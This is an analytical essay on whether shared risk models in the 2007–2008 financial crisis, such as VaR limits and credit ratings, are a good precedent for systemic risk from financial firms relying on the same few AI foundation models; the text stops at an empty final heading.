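# Shared risk models in the 2007–2008 crisis as evidence about firms that rely on one AI model

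## The prediction and the terms needed to test it

Banks, insurers and asset managers increasingly rely on artificial intelligence models from a small number of companies. Many regulators and economists expect this to make the financial system more fragile, because firms that use the same model will make the same mistakes and act on them at the same time. They often cite the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as a precedent. Before the crisis, large banks measured their trading risk by similar methods, and investors bought mortgage securities based on ratings from the same three agencies. Many of them then lost money together, and many sold at the same time. Firms can lose money together for reasons other than a common model, so researchers have to check what part the common models played. They can do this using bank records, trading records and rating histories from the period.

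The AI systems in question are foundation models, large models that many organisations use for many different tasks. The term comes from a 2021 Stanford workshop report, which defined such a model as one "trained on broad data at scale" that users can then adapt (quoted in *Should attention be all we need?*, 2022). Current examples are the flagship products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, Danielsson (2026) argues that only a handful of firms can afford the computing power, data and talent to build these models, so most financial institutions will probably end up with the same few. Models that anyone can download widen the choice less than one might hope, since their developers train them on much the same data.

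Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes computer scientists' conjecture that shared datasets and foundation models would leave some people with a bad outcome from every system they encountered. In finance, the harm can also spread through market prices to firms that never used the model.

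### How its holders put the prediction

Gensler and Bailey (2020) gave an early full statement of the prediction for finance in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*. They warned that broad adoption of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might over time make the financial system more uniform and more interconnected. Gary Gensler was then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and became chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021; Lily Bailey was his research assistant.

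Much of their case rests on data. In a passage quoted in Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, they wrote that models built on the same datasets would probably generate "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep", leading to crowding and herding. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) sets out their other reasons. Few people know how to build these models, and those few tend to have similar backgrounds. Rules about which models are acceptable could push firms towards a handful of large providers. Newer kinds of data, such as phone locations and internet use, do not go back far enough to cover a complete financial cycle, so models trained on them would all have the same gap. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) similarly argue that crises are too infrequent and too unlike one another for machine-learning models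 to learn much from them.

Gensler made a shorter version of this argument while in office. CoinDesk's *SEC's Gensler Says AI Could Play Big Role in Future Financial Crises* (2023) reported a speech in which he said AI could promote herding because firms would be "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". FedScoop covered another occasion on which he worried that the whole sector would come to rely on a few central nodes and that those nodes might "have it wrong". These claims differ because herding doesn't require the shared signal to be wrong, and firms that all act on a correct signal may still push a price too far.

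Both versions are still current in 2026. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reported a warning from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. The committee said that similar models could lead many firms to react to a shock in the same way and so reinforce price moves. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) claims more broadly that recent AI developments are deepening interconnections "through common technologies and providers", which would cover an outage as well as a shared misjudgement. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered how AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence, might respond to similar information at different firms. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous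 financial AI* (2026), it concluded that the agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if every agent worked as intended, though it judged their present use in systemically important functions to be limited. A European Central Bank study of the same month extended the concern to firms that use one technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

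Danielsson's slides set out the reasoning most explicitly. Institutions with the same model identify the same risk at the same moment and act on it together. When they all sell, nobody is buying, and the price falls further than the news warrants. The slides also warn that whatever the model misses, all its users miss, including supervisors if they have adopted it too, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a monograph of August 2026, gives the general principle behind such warnings. It assumes that distress mostly strikes firms separately, so the system can spread the loss, and argues that a fault in a common foundation model would strike them all at once.

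### Value-at-Risk, credit ratings and fire sales

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. If the portfolio is worth V and its daily returns follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

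VaR = 2.33 × σ × V

where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the worst 1% of a bell curve. A portfolio of $500 million with a σ of 1% has a VaR of about $11.7 million. If markets become twice as volatile, the figure doubles, although the bank has bought nothing. Another way to compute VaR is historical simulation, which dispenses with the bell curve: the bank applies past market moves to today's positions and reads off the loss that only the worst 1% of those days would have exceeded. Both ways lean on the past, and neither gives any indication of how bad the worst 1% can get. A day on which the actual loss is larger than the forecast is an exceedance.

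The share of banks reporting VaR rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001 in disclosure surveys by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision (Jorion, 2007, *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*). The committee's own rules had much to do with this. From January 1998, banks could use their internal VaR models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses, and this usually required less capital than the standard method. The rules set a 1% probability, a period of ten trading days and, in general, a minimum of one year of past data. In practice, the general charge was at least three times the average VaR of the last sixty business days. A bank with more than four exceedances in a year faced a higher multiplier, which reached four at ten exceedances. Banks also had to use the regulatory VaR figure in their own management decisions.

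Before the crisis, banks shared a specification for their risk models, but each built its own model and ran it on its own positions. Two banks that query the same foundation model share much more, at least in software.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes, given as a letter grade, with AAA the highest. Many investors relied on ratings in place of their own analysis, and regulators wrote them into their rules. US money market funds, which take in savers' cash and lend it out for short periods, could buy only short-term debt of high quality, and ratings largely determined which debt qualified. Under the US bank capital rules of the time, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of privately issued mortgage securities rated AAA or AA, and $8 if the rating was BBB. A downgrade from AA to BBB could therefore multiply the requirement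 by five, whatever the bank thought of the security.

A fire sale is a forced sale at a price below what the asset would fetch if the seller could wait. The discount depends on price impact, which is how far a sale of a given size moves the price. Price impact is greatest when the buyers who know the asset best are also short of money. The sale then hurts other holders of the asset, who must value their holdings at the lower price.

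### The crisis in outline

US house prices peaked in 2006, and defaults soon rose among subprime borrowers, who had weak credit histories. By then lenders had sold most of these loans, and banks had pooled them into securities. Banks had also pooled slices of those securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), large parts of which carried AAA ratings. In July 2007 Moody's and Standard & Poor's began downgrading subprime securities by the hundred, and the downgrades continued through 2008.

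In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by statistical rules, lost heavily. Their strategies had nothing to do with mortgages, and the stock market as a whole moved much less than the funds did. The funds recovered part of the loss by the end of the week. Danielsson gives the common explanation that funds with the same strategies closed their positions at the same time.

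That same week the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds because it could not value their mortgage holdings. Lenders then became unwilling to renew asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that had financed many mortgage securities, and borrowers who could not renew it had to find cash elsewhere or sell assets. Bear Stearns, a US investment bank, lost its short-term funding in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought the bank with help from the Federal Reserve. Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. A day later a money market fund that held Lehman debt announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar. Investors fled similar funds, and short-term lending between financial firms nearly stopped.

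Common models could have mattered in the VaR figures of bank trading desks, the rules quantitative funds used to pick shares, and the methods rating agencies used for mortgage securities. The loss of short-term funding can be explained without a common model, because a lender who fears that other lenders will withdraw has reason enough to withdraw first.

### Three links

The prediction bundles together claims that can hold or fail separately. It needs all of these:

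1. A shared model gives firms similar outputs.
2. Similar outputs become similar actions at the same time.
3. Those actions damage the system.

Firms that share a formula with fixed inputs will, almost trivially, get similar outputs. Whether this also holds for firms that share a foundation model has to be tested, because they give it different instructions and data. The relevant measure is error correlation, which is how much more often two models or firms are wrong together than they would be if their errors were independent.

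How a firm acts on a model's output also depends on the firm's own circumstances. Two banks may receive the same pessimistic forecast while one has capital to spare and the other has reached a binding limit, meaning a risk, capital or borrowing limit that forces it to act. Their holdings matter too. Jorion points out that if banks under VaR limits started from different positions, they could trade with one another, with little effect on prices. Selling in the same direction requires overlapping positions, meaning that many firms hold the same or similar assets. Firms can also act alike by buying, as investors who trusted the same AAA ratings did for years.

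Whether the system suffers depends on how much the group sells relative to the market and on who is willing to buy. Every trade has a buyer as well as a seller, so herding can only describe a subset of the market, as Jorion notes. If pension funds or foreign investors with cash buy at a small discount, the sellers have herded with little effect on the system.

### Two kinds of herding

Jorion divides theories of herding into two families. In information-based herding, firms act alike because of what they believe. In the strict version, they imitate others they think are better informed. A looser version, needed for the debate about AI, also includes firms that draw the same conclusion from the same information. In constraint-based herding, firms act alike because similar limits force them to, whatever they believe. For example, a lender's demand for more collateral has this effect on a hedge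 fund. Jorion places selling under VaR limits closest to constraint-based herding.

The VaR formula shows why. Suppose the bank with the $500 million portfolio has a VaR limit of $12 million. When σ rises from 1% to 2%, its VaR rises to about $23 million, and it must sell nearly half its portfolio to get back under the limit, even if its traders are convinced that prices are already too low. A second bank with the same assets and an equally tight limit but a different model would have to do much the same, provided its model also reflected the rise in volatility, as any reasonable one would.

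The strength of the analogy with AI depends on why firms acted alike in 2007–2008. If they went wrong together because they believed the same faulty output, the crisis is a close precedent, because a foundation model also supplies forecasts and judgements that its users may believe. If they sold because limits and lenders forced them to, the crisis is mainly evidence about borrowing, limits and overlapping positions. It would then bear on AI only where a firm ties a model's output to a limit, or where firms have already followed the model into the same assets. The remedy also depends on the cause, since a wider choice of models helps against a shared false belief but does little for firms that have all reached their limits.

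People who cite the crisis do not all mean the same episode. Vereckey reports that Gensler and Bailey pointed to the sector's overreliance on Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, which is largely a matter of belief. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *'Deep learning' foreshadows risks, says Gensler* quotes later remarks in which Gensler spoke of herding in subprime mortgages. Danielsson compares AI to the quantitative funds of August 2007, whose strategies were alike but whose sales may well have been forced. Critics had already charged after the market turmoil of 1998 that VaR limits create a vicious circle. Ratings involve both belief and forced sales, since investors believed them while the market rose and rules tied to them could compel sales when it fell.

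The two kinds are hard to tell apart because they can look identical from outside. Jorion warns that firms' positions may also move together because the same news reached everyone, or because many traders follow rules such as buying whatever has just gone up. A record of firms selling together is therefore weak evidence about why they sold. Jorion instead looked for signs of similar positions in US banks' trading results and VaR-based capital charges. A more direct test would compare firms that held the same assets and had the same information but differed in how close they were to a limit. If only the firms close to a limit sold, belief in a common model would be a poor explanation.

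## How a shared risk limit can, in theory, make firms sell together

Avinash Persaud, then head of global trading and research at State Street Bank, gave an influential account of how VaR limits could turn a fall in prices into a rout. It appeared in 2000 as Euromoney's *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*, and Institutional Investor's *mass in motion* reported that the argument had won a prize from the Institute of International Finance. Jorion later drew it as a circle:

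1. The price of an asset falls by more than it usually moves in a day.
2. Banks that hold the asset raise their estimates of its volatility.
3. VaR rises with volatility, and some banks find themselves over their limits.
4. Those banks sell until they are back within the limits.
5. Their sales push the price down further, and volatility estimates rise again.

Banks have some choice about whether to sell. Jorion quotes a 1999 article in The Economist that gave a bank in this position two options, to add capital or to reduce its positions. But capital is hard to find when other banks are looking for it too. Managers could also raise the limit, but if they did so whenever it was reached, it would do little to restrict risk.

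In Persaud's example, many banks have come to own both Korean property and British technology shares, two assets with little in common. Bad news makes the technology shares volatile, and the banks that own the most of them reach their limits on "daily earnings at risk", a one-day VaR. They cut their risk by selling both assets together, so Korean property prices fall although nothing has happened in Korea. These sales can then push other banks to their risk limits.

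Persaud also explained why banks would own the same assets. Copying other investors is the best way to exploit what they know. Banks also often judge and pay people by comparison with their peers, and someone who is wrong alone is more likely to lose their job than someone whose peers are wrong too. His account therefore includes both kinds of herding. Information and career incentives lead banks to buy the same assets, and limits based on the VaR model, which plays no part in the buying, later make them sell.

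### The multiplier

Suppose each round of selling causes a further fall equal to a share k of the last one. An initial fall F then grows to

F × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = F / (1 − k)

The total fall is twice the initial fall when k = 0.5 and five times the initial fall when k = 0.8. If k reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and selling stops only when the sellers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

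The share k is the amount firms sell in response to a 1% fall, multiplied by the price impact of each unit they sell. The risk model and the limit affect only the amount sold. Price impact depends on the other people in the market, so the same banks with the same software could do great damage in a thin market and almost none in a deep one.

The total is also very sensitive to k when k is already high. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 makes little difference, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total fall. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) compared this with London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. When the bridge moved, everyone on it shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further. Engineers later found that the movement grew only slightly as the number of people rose to 156, then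 grew sharply when ten more were added. The pedestrians were all reacting to the same movement, without copying one another or sharing an opinion about the bridge.

Danielsson and Shin concluded from this that risk arises within a system when people react to their surroundings and in doing so change them. A VaR model leaves out the effect of those reactions. It treats price moves like spins of a roulette wheel, which do not depend on anyone's bets. Danielsson and Shin thought markets in a crisis were closer to poker.

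### What the formal models assume and derive

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated a market in which prices depend on what traders do, both with and without a VaR constraint on trading. With the constraint, prices were lower on average and more volatile, and liquidity was lower, meaning that it was harder to trade without moving the price. All these effects were especially pronounced in crises. In the related simulations of *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, price slumps were deeper and lasted longer.

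This shows that the loop can arise in a market whose prices balance supply and demand, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. In some equilibrium models, VaR limits tend to reduce volatility. Jorion's review of the theory also reports mixed findings. He cites work by Basak and Shapiro in which strict VaR limits could lead banks to take more risk once they had breached them, and work by Cuoco and Liu in which VaR limits are very effective at curbing risk if banks reapply them continually.

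*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) describes a market in which the lenders use the VaR model. Some customers want to sell now, others will want to buy later, and speculators, such as hedge funds and dealers, hold the asset in between. The speculators buy with borrowed money. For each share they must put up a margin, the part of the price that the lender will not finance, and their total margin cannot exceed their capital. Lenders set the margin equal to the position's VaR, typically at the 1% level.

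How lenders change the margin when a price falls depends on what they know. If they know the asset's true value, they can see that a price below it will probably recover. The expected recovery protects them against loss, so they lower the margin as the price falls, and speculators can buy more. If lenders see only prices, they may mistake a shortage of buyers for bad news about the asset. They then raise the margin when the price moves sharply, just when speculators need more credit. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call the first kind of margin stabilising and the second destabilising, though both come from a 1% VaR rule. They thought the destabilising kind was closer to practice because lenders mostly base margins on past price moves, and because margins on S&P 500 share index futures rose in the crises of 1987, 1990, 1998 and 2007.

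They illustrate the destabilising case with numbers. A share last traded at 130, and its true value has since fallen to 120. Customers want to sell 30 shares, and speculators have capital of 900. The margin per share is roughly

2.33 × (10 + 0.3 × the size of the price change)

At a price of 120, this comes to about 30, so speculators have just enough capital to take all 30 shares, and the price can settle at the true value. But it can also settle at about 94, where the larger price change has raised the margin and speculators can carry fewer shares. If speculators lose 150 of their capital elsewhere, the price can settle only far below 120. A small loss can therefore cause a sudden large fall. The speculators in this example know that the share is worth 120 and would buy it for less, but they can't finance the purchase.

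The model also gives the multiplier a precise meaning. When the price falls by a dollar, customers become less eager to sell, so speculators need to hold fewer shares, which releases capital. Call the amount released A. The same fall uses up capital, because speculators lose money on shares they already own and lenders ask for more margin on each share. Call that amount B. For each dollar of capital that constrained speculators lose, the price falls by

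1 / (A − B) = (1 / A) × 1 / (1 − B/A)

so k is B/A, the capital a fall uses up divided by the capital it releases. Each term of the series is one turn of the loop. Losses and higher margins do more damage together than separately. If each contributes 0.4 to k, either alone would multiply the fall by about 1.7, but together they multiply it by five.

When speculators have capital to spare, the price in the model equals the true value, and a small loss of capital doesn't change the price. The lenders still use the same VaR formula. However, speculators who fear reaching the constraint later hold back, so liquidity can fall somewhat before anyone reaches it.

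### One bank with a slow model or a fast one

How quickly a risk model reacts can determine whether a bank sells at all. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of an asset with a daily volatility of 1%, which puts it exactly at its fixed VaR limit of $2.33 million. The price then falls 5% in a day, leaving the holding worth $95 million.

A fall of 5% is five times the usual daily move. Volatility models average squared moves, so in the average this day counts as much as 25 ordinary days. The new estimate depends on the weight the bank gives to the latest day. Suppose it weights the last 250 days equally:

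σ² = (249 × 1 + 25) / 250 = 1.096, so σ ≈ 1.05%

The limit now allows a position of 100/1.05, or about 95.2. The fall has already reduced the bank's position to 95, so the bank sells nothing.

An exponentially weighted model gives recent days more weight. With a decay factor of 0.94, each day has 94% of the weight of the day after it, and the latest day has a weight of 6%:

σ² = 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, so σ ≈ 1.56%

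The limit now allows a position of only about 64, so the bank must sell 31, nearly a third of what it has left.

The bank with the slow model avoids having to sell by only half a million dollars. If its managers responded to the loss by cutting the limit by 10%, it would have to sell about $9 million. A slow model also doesn't protect a bank from lasting turbulence. Suppose the price alternately falls and rises 5% a day for ten days. It ends only about 1% lower, but even the equal-weighted estimate reaches 1.4%, and the limit then allows a position of about $71 million.

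Before the crisis, the Basel rules pushed banks towards models that reacted slowly. Jorion notes that requiring a year's data ruled out fast-moving volatility models and made capital requirements change slowly. This complicates the usual complaint about VaR, because a bank that followed the rules closely was less likely to sell after one bad day than a bank with a more responsive model, even if the responsive model forecast the next day's risk better.

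### Ten banks

Ten banks with the same position and the same limit would sell nothing after the 5% fall if they all used the slow model, and 310 in total if they all used the fast one.

Suppose that selling 100 lowers the price by 1%. The banks' sales then cause a second fall of 3.1%. Each bank raises its volatility estimate to about 1.69% and has to sell another 3, which lowers the price by a further 0.3%. The selling then stops, with the price down about 8.2% in total, compared with 5% if the banks had used slow models. The second fall was about 0.6 of the first, and if k had stayed constant at that level, the total fall would have been about 13%. The loop fades sooner because a 3.1% fall is only about twice the volatility that the banks now expect. Examples with a constant k can therefore exaggerate the danger from this kind of limit.

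Now suppose that five of the banks own the asset and the other five have sold it short, meaning they have borrowed it, sold it and must eventually buy it back. After the 5% fall, every position has a size of 95 and the fast model allows 64 in either direction, so the five owners must sell 155 in total and the five short sellers must buy 155. They can trade with one another, as Jorion pointed out, so the price doesn't fall any further even though all ten banks have the same model and exceed the same limit on the same day. With seven owners and three short sellers, the banks would have to sell a net 124.

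Banks that own the same asset may also have enough room under their limits to avoid selling. In this example, a bank using less than about two-thirds of its limit before the fall would sell nothing, even with the fast model. A regulator trying to predict how ten such banks will behave would learn more from their positions and the unused part of their limits than from their risk models.

Finally, there must be too few buyers who are free of such limits. If buyers are scarcer, so that selling 100 lowers the price by 2%, the ten owners with fast models drive it down by about 13% in all. Other investors could absorb the sales if they had cash and did not follow similar rules. Persaud (2002), in *Liquidity Black Holes*, worried that more of them were following such rules, because risk management that responds to market prices was spreading from banks to other financial institutions. Firms that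 would normally buy may also run out of money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote an official report on the crash of 19 October 1987, when 13 of the specialist firms that were supposed to keep trading orderly on the New York Stock Exchange ended the day with no buying power.

A single firm can suffer from a shortage of buyers if its position is large enough. In *Risk management for whales*, Cont and Wagalath (2015) studied the credit derivatives that JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had to unwind in 2012. The bank's VaR for the position was around $500 million, but the bank lost $6.2 billion. When Cont and Wagalath included the effect of the bank's own sales on prices, they estimated a VaR of about $10.5 billion over the five months of the sale. Those sales could move the market against JPMorgan even if no other firm shared its model.

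### Selling together with different models

Firms therefore sell together only if they hold overlapping positions on the same side of the market, their limits bind, their risk estimates react quickly enough, and there are too few unconstrained buyers. Ten banks can share a model without selling together if any of these conditions is missing, and they can sell together even if they use different models. The table shows four ways the same bank could estimate volatility after the 5% fall.

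| Volatility estimate | Weight on the latest day | New volatility | Position allowed | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 250 days | 0.4% | 1.05% | 95.5 | 0 |
| Exponential, decay 0.97 | 3% | 1.31% | 76 | 19 |
| Exponential, decay 0.94 | 6% | 1.56% | 64 | 31 |
| Exponential, decay 0.90 | 10% | 1.84% | 54 | 41 |

Banks using the three exponential models estimate risk quite differently, but they all sell on the same day. Mixing models changes how much the group sells, and delays the selling if some of the models are slow, but it doesn't lead any of these banks to buy.

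Some limits involve no risk model. Cont and Wagalath consider a fund that may hold assets worth at most 33 times its capital and starts at 25 times. If its assets lose more than 1% of their value, it has to sell. A 2% loss wipes out half its capital and forces it to sell about a third of its remaining assets. Applying this limit requires only the value of the assets and the size of the debt. Jorion adds other reasons to sell into a falling market, including margin calls and stop-loss rules, under which a trader sells once a loss reaches a set size.

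The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had prepared for margin calls. According to Brunnermeier and Pedersen, it expected the margin on top-rated commercial mortgage securities to rise from 2% to 10% in a severe crisis, and it had persuaded lenders to fix its margins for several weeks on many of its loans. But other funds and bank trading desks had copied its trades, as Danielsson and Shin describe, and many had no such protection. When lenders demanded more margin in the summer of 1998, the imitators had to sell. LTCM held the same positions, so they lost value despite its better loan terms, and fourteen banks took over the fund that September.

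A shared model matters more when firms trade directly on its output. Before the 1987 crash, fund managers with about $100 billion, some 3% of the value of the US stock market, used portfolio insurance, a formula for limiting losses by selling shares as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose. The formula required sales even when no lender or VaR limit did. Danielsson and Shin report that the market fell about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. Under the formula, managers should have sold about $12 billion of shares or futures, but they had sold only $4 billion, so much of the selling was still to come when trading opened on Monday 19 October.

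Recent work on AI also distinguishes between a model and the rule that firms attach to it. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation of AI investment advisers, synchronised risk rules caused market-wide selling, and spreading clients across more AI providers made almost no difference to it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British regulators suspended one such rule for several weeks, a test that required life insurers to show that they would remain solvent if share prices fell by another 25%. An insurer close to failing the test no longer had to sell shares to pass it, whichever model it used.

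## What bank records show about Value-at-Risk figures moving together

Banks keep their trading positions and internal risk limits secret, so outsiders can't check directly whether banks meet the conditions for selling together. But supervisors collect banks' VaR figures and trading results. If a shared method gives banks similar outputs, their VaR figures should rise and fall together. If the banks also hold similar positions, they should make and lose money at the same time. Researchers looked for both patterns years before the crisis and found little sign of either.

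### Tests from before the crisis

Jorion used the quarterly reports that US bank holding companies file with the Federal Reserve. Eleven of these companies had complete records from March 1998 to September 2003, and they accounted for more than 90% of the capital that the Basel rules required reporting banks to hold against trading losses. This requirement, the market risk charge, follows VaR, so it gives a rough measure of the risk each bank's model calculated for its positions. Quarterly changes in the charge were almost unrelated between banks, with an average correlation of −0.033 across the 55 possible pairs. The correlation differed significantly from zero for only one pair, Citicorp and the American arm of Deutsche Bank, and chance alone would usually produce two or three such pairs.

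The third quarter of 1998 was the obvious test, because Russia defaulted, LTCM nearly failed and critics blamed VaR for the turmoil. The total charge rose only 4.5% that quarter, well within its usual range. Bank of New York's charge nearly doubled, while Keycorp's fell by more than half.

These figures are weaker evidence against the feedback loop than they seem. VaR depends on both volatility and the size of the position. A bank that has reached its limit and sells as volatility rises will report the same VaR as before, so a flat charge could mean either that nothing happened or that the bank sold half its portfolio. Jorion notes that volatility may have risen while banks cut their positions.

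Trading revenues avoid the problem because banks with the same positions would lose money together whatever happened to their VaR. Over 35 quarters from 1995, the correlation between two banks' revenues averaged 0.163. It was no higher within any one kind of trading, at 0.149 for shares, about 0.07 for bonds and currencies, and slightly below zero for commodities. Jorion concluded that the case against VaR had no empirical support.

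JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America were an important exception to the average. They had a correlation of 0.709 and together held more than two-thirds of the group's trading assets, but the average gives this pair the same weight as Keycorp and Mellon, which together held well under 1%. The group's total trading revenue turned negative only once, in the third quarter of 1998, because of losses at the larger banks. Jorion thought the link between the two largest banks might be a concern but pointed out that trading was a small part of the risk US commercial banks ran.

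Quarterly data also miss short-term trading, since a bank can sell heavily one week and buy back the next without either trade appearing in its quarterly report. Revenue is an imperfect guide to positions too, because it includes fees and profit from dealing with customers. Jorion acknowledged that a sample with only one crisis can't show how correlations behave in crises generally. Kodres and Pritsker, whom Jorion cites, measured positions more directly, using daily records of large investors' futures holdings. They found that changes in holdings had average correlations close to zero within groups such as commercial banks and hedge funds.

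*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses confidential daily figures from six large US banks for January 1998 to March 2000. Daily trading results were positively correlated between every pair of banks, but most of the correlations were below 0.2, even between August and October 1998. Correlations between the banks' VaR figures were negative as often as positive.

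Yet 14 of the sample's 16 exceedances fell in those three months, and they occurred at five of the six banks. Daily correlations can understate this kind of shared trouble, because a heavy loss at one bank on Monday and at another on Thursday may look unrelated. When Berkowitz and O'Brien added up results over five days, the correlations roughly doubled.

They also compared the banks' VaR with a GARCH model, a standard statistical method that revises its estimate of volatility every day:

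σ²(tomorrow) = a + b × σ²(today) + c × (today's surprise)²

A surprise is the gap between the actual result and the expected one. The exponentially weighted model in the ten-bank example is the special case where a is zero, b is 0.94 and c is 0.06. Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted a GARCH model to each bank's own trading results. At four of the five banks with exceedances, the model's VaR for August to October 1998 was 80% to 250% higher than in the previous three months. The change in the banks' own VaR figures ranged from a 20% fall to a 30% rise.

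Cuts in positions can't fully explain why the banks' VaR figures moved so little, because the swings in their trading results grew at the same time. The models reacted slowly. A 30% rise in VaR would have forced a bank to sell only if it had started close to its limit.

### Five banks in the crisis

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) is a similar study of daily data from five large US banks. The data begin in the early 2000s for most of the banks and cover all the main events of the crisis, which the study dates from June 2007. Three of the five banks used standard historical simulation.

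Before the crisis, the banks' VaR figures were very cautious, at roughly twice the loss that the banks exceeded on 1% of days. This was partly because reported trading results included fees and interest, which the VaR models left out. During the crisis, the figures were far too low.

| Bank | Exceedances before the crisis | Exceedances during the crisis | Average VaR multiplied by | Actual 1% loss multiplied by |
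|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% of days | 4.0% | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | none | 10.0% | 2.2 | 59 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 4 | none | 5.1% | 1.9 | 22 |
| 5 | too little data | 2.7% | too little data | too little data |

The last column compares the loss that each bank exceeded on 1% of days during the crisis with the same measure from before the crisis. Banks 2 and 4 had some very large one-day losses, and their VaR figures did not help predict how much their results would swing the next day. *A VAR, VAR better thing?*, an early article on the problem in the trade magazine *Risk*, reported that several banks had losses above their VaR on multiple days in late 2007.

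Over the whole period, exceedance rates at four of the five banks didn't differ significantly from the intended 1%, so a supervisor who checked only the long-run average would have passed them. But almost all the exceedances came during the crisis, and at three of the banks they also clustered within it. Bank 2, the worst performer, had exceedances so often that they showed no significant clustering.

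The banks' VaR figures also began to move together. Correlations between pairs of banks ranged from −0.11 to 0.71 before the crisis and from 0.58 to 0.82 during it. For the four banks with enough data from both periods, the average rose from 0.19 to 0.71. The average correlation between the same banks' daily trading results fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

O'Brien and Szerszen attribute the jump in VaR correlations to all the banks adjusting slowly, over months, rather than to their models responding at once to the same market moves. If they are right, the jump doesn't confirm that common risk models make banks sell together, although it could be read that way.

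During the crisis, between 78% and 90% of the variation in each bank's VaR came from movements that took longer than a quarter, and at most about 3% came from movements within a week. By contrast, at least 80% of the variation in trading results came from movements within a quarter. Two figures that both climb slowly for a year and a half will be highly correlated even if their daily changes are unrelated. The slow movements were large enough to account for all ten of the crisis correlations. Jorion's average of −0.033 is a correlation between quarterly changes, so it isn't comparable with these correlations between levels.

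O'Brien and Szerszen doubted that figures that changed so slowly could drive the strong feedback theorists had predicted. That seems right for a sudden rout like the one in August 2007, but it is less clear for the crisis as a whole, because a VaR that rises for months can gradually squeeze a bank close to its limit. The data can't settle this question because they include neither limits nor sales.

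This slowness led all five banks to understate their risk during the same months, which could have encouraged them to keep positions they would otherwise have cut. If so, the common method contributed to joint losses by delaying sales. This is closer to the warning that users of one model will all overlook the same risks than to the warning that they will all sell at once.

A faster-reacting method would have corrected part of the error. O'Brien and Szerszen fitted GARCH models to the five banks' trading results and found that exceedances were fewer and no longer clustered. There were still too many, and at the three better-performing banks the GARCH VaR averaged only about two-thirds of the actual 1% loss. After a single very large loss, the models predicted bigger swings than followed. For most of the banks, they also forecast the next day's swings slightly less well than the bank's own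 VaR did. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, by Tran, Gilder and Joseph, used data from seven banks for 2001 to 2014 and also found that GARCH-type models did best in the crisis.

If all five banks had tied their limits to GARCH models, the models' overreaction could have caused joint selling. A large loss would have sharply raised VaR the next day, and a bank near its limit would have had to sell because of a forecast that was often too high.

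### Why the approved models were slow

Value-at-Risk (VaR) calculated by historical simulation responds slowly to new losses. If a bank uses the last three years of market moves, about 750 trading days and close to the average among the five banks, its 1% VaR is roughly the eighth-worst of the simulated daily losses. One terrible day moves the VaR only from the old eighth-worst loss to the old seventh-worst. It takes about eight such days before the VaR depends only on losses from the crisis. Some of the banks also loaded new market data only once a quarter, and the average delay was about a month.

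Besides setting the one-year minimum, the Basel rules required the observations in a weighted average to be at least six months old on average, which ruled out most of the models that react faster. In the exponential model with a decay factor of 0.94, the average age is about 17 trading days. Jorion notes that the standard version of RiskMetrics, the best-known model of this type, didn't comply because it gave recent days too much weight. An average age of six months would require a decay factor of about 0.992. In the earlier example of a 5% fall, a bank using that factor would sell about 3 of its remaining 95, compared with 31 at 0.94.

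The sixty-day average in the capital charge added further delay. If a bank's VaR doubled overnight and stayed there, the average would be only a third higher after twenty trading days and would take the full sixty to double. The latest day's VaR counted only if it was more than three times the average. According to research that Jorion cites, the charge made up only about 2% of the total capital requirement at large US banks, and these banks held more capital than they needed. The charge was therefore unlikely to force a bank to sell before the crisis, although a trading desk's internal limit still could.

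The multiplier, one part of the charge, could rise faster. It went up for banks with more than four exceedances in a year. At the rates in the table, each of the five banks would have had about 7 to 25 exceedances in a year of crisis trading. Supervisors had some discretion, but the rule was designed to raise a bank's requirement after its model had failed. When several banks' models fail in the same months, the rule raises those banks' requirements at about the same time.

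### How far the banks had the same model

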